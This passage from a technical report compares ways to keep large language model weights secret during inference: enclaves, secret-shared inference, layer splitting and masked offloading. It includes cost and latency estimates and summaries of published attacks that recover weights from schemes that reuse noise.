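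The remaining keys take up 1.6 GB per token, or about 8 GB for a model with 70 billion weights. The dealer could send 8 GB in 6.4 seconds at 10 gigabits per second, or in 0.16 seconds at 400 gigabits per second. Stockpiling keys for the 70-billion-weight model would be impractical, because at one token per second, a day's supply would fill 690 TB.

Each party also has to load its keys into the GPU. In SIGMA's run of BERT-large on unprotected GPUs, moving keys from ordinary memory to the GPU took half of the total time, and communication between the parties took another 28 percent. The transfer would be slower in an enclave, where the protected link carries about 10 GB per second. If each party receives half of the 160 GB that FuseFSS used for 64 tokens, loading its 80 GB would take 8 seconds, almost as long as the whole pass took without protection.

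PUMA avoids a dealer and stored keys by sending more traffic during inference. Using a dealer over a fast link is probably faster, but it requires a third vendor's enclave.

### What caching, drafting and batching save

Without a key-value cache, the 8-billion-weight model would have to reprocess 1,000 tokens for each new one, which would take about 97 seconds instead of 4.8. The cache makes long conversations possible, but it does not reduce the fixed 4.7 seconds. Das and colleagues note that systems for private text generation with a cache became a separate research subject only in 2026, and that most earlier benchmarks don't show the time per token because they only test text classification.

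Speculative decoding spreads the fixed part of each pass's time over several tokens, and *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* applies it to two-party inference. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Ordinary services do this too, but the speedup is greater on shares because extra tokens add so little time to a pass. On the straight line above, a pass over eight drafted tokens takes 5.5 seconds, only 0.7 more than a pass over one. If the large model accepts four of the eight on average, each token takes 1.4 seconds instead of 4.8. The small model can be public, so its weights don't need to be hidden. The speedup depends on how well the small model predicts the large one's output, and it will be smallest where the large model has learned things that the small one has not.

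Mixture-of-experts models save less than one might expect, because keeping the router's choice secret requires the enclaves to do work for unused experts too. CryptoMoE, the system with 16.4 billion weights in the audit, gives every expert the same amount of work. This suits a long prompt, whose tokens spread over many experts, but wastes work on a single new token, which needs only a few. The enclaves also have to hold shares of every expert, so these models make the memory problem worse.

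Serving many users at once lowers the price per token but doesn't shorten the wait. At Erdil's assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, two GPUs that spend 4.8 seconds on each token of the 8-billion-weight model cost about $5,400 per million tokens. If they processed one token for each of 64 users in a single 64-token pass, which takes 10.6 seconds, the price would fall to about $180. Erdil cites 20 cents per million tokens for an ordinary service with a model of this size. The estimate leaves out the dealer and the network, and it assumes that 64 tokens from different conversations take no longer to process than 64 tokens from one text.

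### The price of malicious security

All the figures so far are for semi-honest protocols, which are not enough if one vendor's enclaves fail completely. Only 4 of the 62 systems in the audit protect against malicious parties.

Malicious security used to make inference much slower. Privformer, an earlier three-party system that provided it, ran a small transformer about five times slower than Ditto, a semi-honest system. Comparisons were the main reason, taking half of Privformer's time on a local network and over 80 percent on a slow one.

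*Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reduced this overhead with a form of function secret sharing in which the parties can verify the keys. Verification confirms that the keys are correct, but not that a party uses them honestly, so Mosformer's three servers carry out overlapping copies of each evaluation to detect a false result from any one of them. The servers also make the keys together, which removes the need for a trusted dealer. For functions whose inputs stay within a known range, they switch to shorter numbers of 16 or 32 bits, which cut the running time by 30 percent.

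Mosformer ran 3.4 to 5.3 times faster than Privformer and Falcon, another malicious-secure system. It even ran 1.2 to 9 times faster than several semi-honest systems, including PUMA and BumbleBee. But that comparison covers only the time after a request arrives, and Mosformer does its resource-intensive key generation beforehand. Cheng and colleagues tested it on BERT and GPT-2, which are hundreds of times smaller than a model with 70 billion weights.

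The number of rounds could become a problem at that size. Each comparison in Mosformer takes 18 rounds. If the servers find the largest of 128 attention scores by comparing them in pairs, they need seven levels of comparisons, or 126 rounds per layer, which is more than FuseFSS needs for the entire layer. Over 80 layers, this step alone takes about 10,000 rounds per token, or about 5 seconds at a round trip of half a millisecond.

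*SMASH* (2026) describes a "performance collapse" in existing malicious-secure systems when they scale to large models. It attributes this to the traffic from non-linear functions and the conversion between kinds of shares, and proposes a hybrid protocol to reduce both. SIGMA's two minutes is therefore best read as an optimistic figure for a protocol that still protects the weights after a vendor's enclaves fail.

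### Why fast enclaves have to be neighbours

In *Federated Inference*, Seo, Catak and colleagues (2026) measured how distance affects secret-shared inference. They placed three parties in Amazon data centres and ran two small image-recognition networks, LeNet and ResNet-18.

| Location of the three parties | Round trip | LeNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One zone in Stockholm | 0.2 ms | 0.3 s | 6.2 s |
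| Different zones in Stockholm | 1.2 ms | 0.6 s | 7.1 s |
| London, Paris and Stockholm | 6–32 ms | 9.1 s | 44 s |
| Seoul and Stockholm | 250 ms | 73 s | 310 s |
| South Africa, Sweden and South Korea | 170–295 ms | 84 s | 366 s |

The machines had only two virtual cores and no GPUs, so the calculation was slow. Faster machines would make the relative effect of distance larger, because they would shorten the calculation but not the round trips. Bandwidth also fell with distance, from 4.9 gigabits per second within Stockholm to little more than 100 megabits per second between continents, so network delay was not the only cause of the slowdown.

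Distance sets a minimum round-trip time, because a signal in optical fibre takes about 10 microseconds per kilometre to travel there and back. A round trip of 0.05 milliseconds is therefore possible only within 5 kilometres, and delays from network equipment reduce that to the same building or the one next door. A round trip of 0.5 milliseconds allows up to 50 kilometres. With 20-millisecond round trips between two European capitals, the 7,400 rounds needed for one token from a 70-billion-weight model would take two and a half minutes.

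This conflicts with the reason for splitting the weights. Machines in the same building usually have the same operator, guards and administrators. An employee who can attach an interposer to the Intel server can probably attach one to the AMD server in the next rack. Putting both enclaves in one room, under an operator who may be the thief, could easily raise the chance of a common failure to 4.5 percent. In the earlier example, secret sharing at that level only halves the risk of threshold key release.

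Putting the enclaves far apart does little against an attack over the internet, because a hacker with working exploits for both makes of enclave can use them in two countries as easily as in one. Distance does help against insiders, burglars and governments, who can usually reach only one site or one country, but only if different organisations run the sites. Running the enclaves in separate zones of one cloud company added just 15 percent to the time for ResNet-18, but the same company controls both zones.

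The best compromise is probably two data centres in the same city that belong to different companies. At half a millisecond per round, the rounds would take 3.7 seconds per token instead of 0.4. An intruder would have to get into two buildings, and neither company's staff could reach both sets of shares. Both companies would still be subject to the same courts.

A dealer can be much further away because it sends its keys ahead of time and doesn't wait for a reply. It needs bandwidth rather than short round trips, so an owner could run it in another country or on the owner's premises without slowing the answers.

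The owner could also run one of the compute enclaves itself, as Seo and colleagues suggest for organisations that own models. If the weights can be recovered only by combining every party's share, a thief would then have to break into the owner's machines to get them. But that enclave would need seven GPUs for a model that fits on one in plaintext, and the owner could instead use those seven GPUs to run seven ordinary copies of the model on its own premises.

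## Are there workable designs between the two?

Threshold key release slows a model by a few percent, but one enclave ends up with all the weights. Secret-shared inference avoids this but is thousands of times slower. The designs in between give up some protection for speed, and researchers have broken several of them.

### Dividing the layers between two vendors

The simplest compromise is to put the first 40 layers of an 80-layer model in an enclave on vendor A's chips and the last 40 in an enclave on vendor B's. Each enclave holds its own layers in plaintext and computes at ordinary speed. Enclave A passes each token's activations to enclave B, which finishes the calculation, chooses the next token and sends it back. If each half has its own data key, and the share holders release each key only to the right vendor's machines, an attacker who forges one vendor's attestation report can decrypt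 only half the model.

Companies already divide models this way when they are too large for one GPU, and call it pipeline parallelism. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (Mirzaei and Mitra, 2026) calculates the size of each message by multiplying the number of requests, the tokens in each, the width of the model and the bytes per activation. With a width of 8,192 and 2 bytes per activation, the message for one new token is 16 KB. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens it is 134 MB, which takes about a tenth of a second to cross a 10-gigabit link.

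Each token needs one round trip between the enclaves. If the enclaves are in two data centres in the same city, this adds about 0.5 milliseconds to the usual 14 milliseconds per token. Between two European capitals it adds 20 milliseconds, which still allows 29 tokens per second. Secret-shared inference would take two and a half minutes per token at that distance. An owner can therefore place the halves with different companies in different legal jurisdictions.

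The design needs no extra GPU memory, because a 140 GB model becomes two halves of 70 GB. It needs several requests at a time to keep both enclaves busy, since with only one request, enclave A is idle while B works. In Mirzaei and Mitra's model, two enclaves need nine steps to process eight requests, so each is busy for eight-ninths of the time.

The weakness is that one break exposes half the model. At the invented 5 percent risk per vendor used earlier, a thief has a 0.25 percent chance of getting the whole model, as in two-party sharing, but a 9.8 percent chance of getting at least half of it. As with secret shares, these figures assume that the two enclaves use different makes of GPU.

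### What half a model is worth to a thief

Layer division protects the owner only if the missing half is hard to replace, and there is little evidence on whether it is. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, call it flawed to shield only a model's most sensitive layers, because this protects the model incompletely. They also describe earlier attacks that recover shielded parts by comparing a model with the public one it came from. Similarly, if the owner fine-tuned a public model, a thief with half the layers could fill the gap with the public ones and would probably have a usable model at once.

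If the model was trained from scratch, the thief has to train 40 new layers to fit the stolen 40. In training, the backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. A thief who has the first half of the layers can skip the backward pass through them, which reduces the computation per training token by only a third. Any larger reduction must come from training on fewer tokens. The thief would probably need fewer, because the stolen layers already turn text into useful features, but how many fewer is unclear.

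Which half the thief gets also matters. A thief inside enclave B sees the activations that arrive from A and, with a user account, also knows the prompts that produced them. Each token then provides 8,192 target numbers for training a copy of the first half. A thief inside enclave A has far less to learn from, because only the chosen token comes back. The owner should therefore give the first half to the vendor it trusts less, and B should return tokens rather than complete logits.

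Alternating the layers between the vendors would make things worse, because a thief in either enclave would see what goes into each missing layer and what comes out. The thief could then imitate the missing layers one at a time.

Dividing the layers between enclaves does little to protect prompts. In *SpliTEE*, Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reconstruct prompts from unmasked activations with almost 80 percent accuracy. An attacker who breaks into enclave B can therefore reconstruct prompts that B never received as text.

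The owner could instead split every matrix and put half in each enclave. This is slower and probably less safe. Mirzaei and Mitra count two synchronisations per layer in the usual arrangement, or 160 per token for 80 layers. If each takes a round trip of half a millisecond, they add 80 milliseconds per token, compared with 0.5 for a single round trip. Even between GPUs with fast direct links, the researchers found that communication can take 30 to 40 percent of the time for each token. A thief in one enclave gets half of every matrix and also sees the other enclave's contribution to each layer, which makes the missing halves easier to work out.

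### Letting an untrusted GPU multiply

Masked offloading removes the GPU from the trusted part of the system. A CPU enclave keeps the secrets and sends disguised numbers to an ordinary GPU, which does the large multiplications. This suits machines without a confidential GPU, and it would also protect the weights' owner against a flaw in NVIDIA's defences.

A system called TransLinkGuard hides the weights by shuffling them. Suppose three weights are 7, 2 and 4, and the activations they multiply are 5, 1 and 3, so the correct result is 35 + 2 + 12 = 49. The owner gives the GPU the weights in the order 4, 7, 2, and only the enclave knows how they moved. The enclave must shuffle the activations in the same way. But the GPU has already seen these activations in their original order, so an observer could compare the two lists and find the shuffle. The enclave therefore adds noise first:

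1. It adds the noise 10, 20, 30 to the activations, which gives 15, 21, 33.
2. It shuffles these into 33, 15, 21 and sends them to the GPU.
3. The GPU computes 4 × 33 + 7 × 15 + 2 × 21 = 279.
4. The enclave subtracts the effect of the noise, 7 × 10 + 2 × 20 + 4 × 30 = 230, and gets 49.

Real systems calculate modulo a large prime, so fresh random noise hides the activations completely.

The last step is slow because, to find the noise's effect, the enclave has to multiply the noise by the weights, which is as much work as the multiplication it gave to the GPU. Saini and colleagues measured this step at over 70 milliseconds per layer with LLaMA-3 8B, or more than 2 seconds per token.

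One shortcut is to prepare a few noise vectors and their effects at startup, then combine them using new random multipliers for each request. In the small example, the enclave could store the noise 1, 2, 3 and its effect, 23. Multiplying both by 10 gives the noise 10, 20, 30 and the effect 230. With ten stored vectors, the step took 0.23 milliseconds per layer instead of 70.

### How reused noise gave the weights away

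In February 2026, Saini and colleagues showed that this shortcut exposes the whole model. Their attacker controls everything outside the enclave and can send it any activations to disguise, but does not break the enclave.

In the small example, the attacker first sends three zeros. The enclave returns only noise, in shuffled order, say 12, 4, 8, which reveals that the noise always has the proportions 3:1:2. The attacker then sends 1, 0, 0 and gets back 15, 6, 10. Noise alone would have been 15, 5, 10, so the shuffle moved the 1, along with the first weight, to second place. Repeating this for the other positions reveals the whole shuffle and therefore the original order of the weights.

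With ten stored vectors, the attacker needs slightly more than ten requests with zeros to learn every direction the noise can take. The attacker then builds a filter that removes the noise, after which one request per position is enough.

| Model | Requests for one layer | Time for one layer | All layers at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,346 | 6.2 minutes | 3.3 hours |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,682 | 25.4 minutes | 34 hours |
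| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,258 | 100.7 minutes | 9 days |

The last column is the time for one layer multiplied by the number of layers. The researchers' program used a single processor thread, so a better program could be much faster. The rebuilt 8B model scored the same as the original on a test of school mathematics and produced 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version.

The researchers attacked a simulation of the protocol rather than a running service, and the attack applies to TransLinkGuard only if it uses stored noise. But they argue that such systems need stored noise to run large models fast enough. With fresh noise, their version ran 37 to 55 times slower, and the first token after a 128-token prompt took 187 seconds instead of 3.6.

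Randomly combining a small set of stored masks can never produce more independent masks than the set contains, so an observer who has collected that many samples can remove every later mask. Storing more masks only lengthens the attack in proportion, and using a random subset for each request also failed. To be safe, the enclave would need to store as many masks as each mask has entries, and combining them would take more work than computing the effect of fresh noise directly.

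Secret-shared inference avoids this problem because it reuses a mask only for the same weights and gives each new vector of activations a fresh one. In masked offloading, an enclave could do the same by preparing single-use noise during quiet periods. This shortens the wait for an answer, but someone still has to do one protected multiplication for each one the GPU does.

Reused noise also lets an attacker get past some checks on the GPU's results. The systems Soter and TSQP mix the real activations with test vectors whose correct results the enclave already knows. Both build their tests from a small stored set. Saini and colleagues showed that an attacker can recognise the tests, return correct results for them and falsify everything else.

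Even without these flaws, masked offloading does not divide trust between CPU vendors. The enclave holds the shuffling order for every matrix, and the shuffled weights are already on the GPU, so a thief who breaks that one enclave gets the complete model.

Shuffling has also proved insecure within cryptographic inference. Some systems reveal activations to one party in shuffled order so that it can compute functions such as softmax directly, without slow cryptographic protocols. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) describes an attack that realigns the shuffled activations and then extracts weights that differ from the originals by 0.0001 to 0.01. The researchers demonstrated it only on small models, and the extracted weights become less accurate as models grow.

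### Systems that protect only prompts

Many masked-offloading systems protect prompts but not weights. One example is SpliTEE, an inference system that Batan Arachchige and colleagues published in September 2026. An Intel TDX enclave handles the prompt, and an ordinary GPU holds the weights in plaintext and multiplies them by noisy activations. Anyone who controls the GPU can copy those weights without attacking the enclave.

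SpliTEE adds noise based on differential privacy, a method that limits how much an observer can learn about any one token. This lets the model keep its usual floating-point numbers, whereas older systems convert them to whole numbers and lose some accuracy. The formal guarantee covers only one offloaded operation, although each prompt goes through many. The researchers say covering all of them would take an overwhelming amount of noise. As evidence of privacy, they instead report that their own attacks failed to reconstruct the prompts.

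*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Talaria, which protects prompts and answers but leaves the weights in plaintext on the provider's GPU. In the paper's tests, masking cut the share of tokens an attacker could reconstruct from over 97.5 percent to 1.34 percent.

But Talaria builds each mask by mixing a fixed set of vectors, fewer than the model's width, which is the same pattern that failed in TransLinkGuard. The provider knows these vectors because its GPU multiplies them by the weights during setup. By the same reasoning as in the February attack, the provider should be able to filter out the masks and recover part of each activation. No published attack on Talaria seems to have tried this, and Huang and colleagues used other methods in their tests.

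### Protecting selected weights

*SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) is designed to protect weights, including those of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust an existing model. It puts the parts its authors consider most sensitive in an Intel SGX enclave and the rest on a GPU. The prototype ran a LLaMA-2 model, cut down to four layers, on a desktop processor and a gaming GPU.

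The paper is inconsistent about which parts run in the enclave and which run on the GPU. Its abstract assigns the non-linear functions to the enclave, but its table of components lists the activation functions on the GPU. The table also lists the query, key, value and feed-forward matrices in the enclave, and these hold about 92 percent of the weights in a layer of Llama 2 7B. If the table is right, a thief who breaks the enclave gets nearly all the weights, and it is hard to see how the system could be so much faster than running the whole model in the enclave. If the abstract is right, the safety of the offloaded matrices depends on how the system masks them. Nayan and colleagues tested attacks that use the model's answers to build an imitation of it, but not the kind of attack that defeated TransLinkGuard.

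| System | What it protects | Compared with an unprotected GPU | Compared with a CPU enclave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureInfer | Weights | 2.06 times slower | 4.7 times faster |
| SpliTEE | Prompts | Roughly 5 to 14 times slower | Nearly 2 times faster |
| TransLinkGuard, reused noise | Weights, until the attack | 13 times slower | Not compared |

The range for SpliTEE combines two results from the paper, which found an ordinary GPU to be 10 to 27 times faster than TDX alone. All three systems are much slower than a confidential Blackwell GPU, so they make sense mainly for owners who cannot get such a GPU or do not trust it.

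FLUTE, the partly encrypted system mentioned earlier, applies the same idea to function secret sharing between two parties. Das and colleagues consider its protection weaker and leave it out of their record of the largest protected models, so the size of its model does not show that full secret sharing is practical for 70 billion weights. Encryption does not protect weights or prompts in the parts it does not cover, and an owner would first have to establish what each server can see there. For models whose weights must stay private, Das and colleagues recommend two-party protocols that hide both the input and the model, and advise against split or statistical schemes that reveal weights.

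### Sharing only an adapter

Some companies build on a public model, so they have little to hide except an adapter. LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. For an 8,192 by 8,192 weight matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 262,144 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many. Secret-sharing only the adapter and leaving the rest in plaintext seems natural.

Keeping only the adapter secret saves little computation. If the enclaves can see the activations on both sides of an adapted matrix, a thief in one of them can subtract the public model's contribution and solve for the adapter after about 8,192 tokens. The activations must therefore stay secret from the first adapter onwards, and the enclaves have to compute every later softmax and activation function on shares. Leaving the other weights public saves memory and traffic, but the earlier estimate of 4.8 seconds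 per token for FuseFSS with 8 billion weights already assumed public weights, so it includes that saving.

Protecting an adapter takes much less computation if it comes after the public model, because the model can then run normally. *HE-OFT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning under homomorphic encryption, cites a system that encrypts only the adapter and takes 2.26 seconds to classify a small image. The paper also notes that a trained part inside the model would bring back the full problem of private transformer inference.

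The lower-overhead version has its own weakness, because anyone can run the public model and calculate the adapter's inputs. If the adapter is a single matrix and the service returns complete scores, a customer can solve for the matrix with as many queries as it has inputs, without breaking any enclave. As with logits, the service should return only the final choice.

### Running several copies and comparing them

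An owner could also run the same calculation on several vendors' enclaves and compare the results. *MVTEE* (Qin and Gu, 2025) describes such a system, designed to catch hardware faults and software bugs. It cites more than 140 overflow and memory-corruption flaws in the machine-learning library TensorFlow since 2019.

MVTEE cuts the model into parts and runs several versions of each part in separate enclaves. The versions do the same calculation with different libraries, compilers or hardware, so a bug in one is unlikely to affect the others in the same way. A monitor, also in an enclave, compares their results at the end of each part. If the results differ, it can take a vote, stop the service or replace the faulty version. To save computing power, the owner can run multiple versions of only the most sensitive parts. According to Qin and Gu, the overhead is acceptable when the parts run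 one after another, and performance stays about the same or improves when they work on different requests at once.

This protects the answers but makes the weights easier to steal. A thief who only reads memory does not change any results, so the monitor does not detect the theft. If three vendors' enclaves each hold a full copy, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of being broken, the chance of losing the weights is 14.3 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single enclave.

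MVTEE limits the damage somewhat, because each enclave holds only one part of the model, but a thief could steal that part from any of several enclaves. The monitor is a more serious weakness, because it checks the other enclaves' attestation and distributes their keys. A thief who breaks it could probably unlock every part. Qin and Gu assume that MVTEE's own components contain no errors. An owner who needs these checks could put the monitor's keys under threshold key release, but every additional copy of the weights would still need protection.
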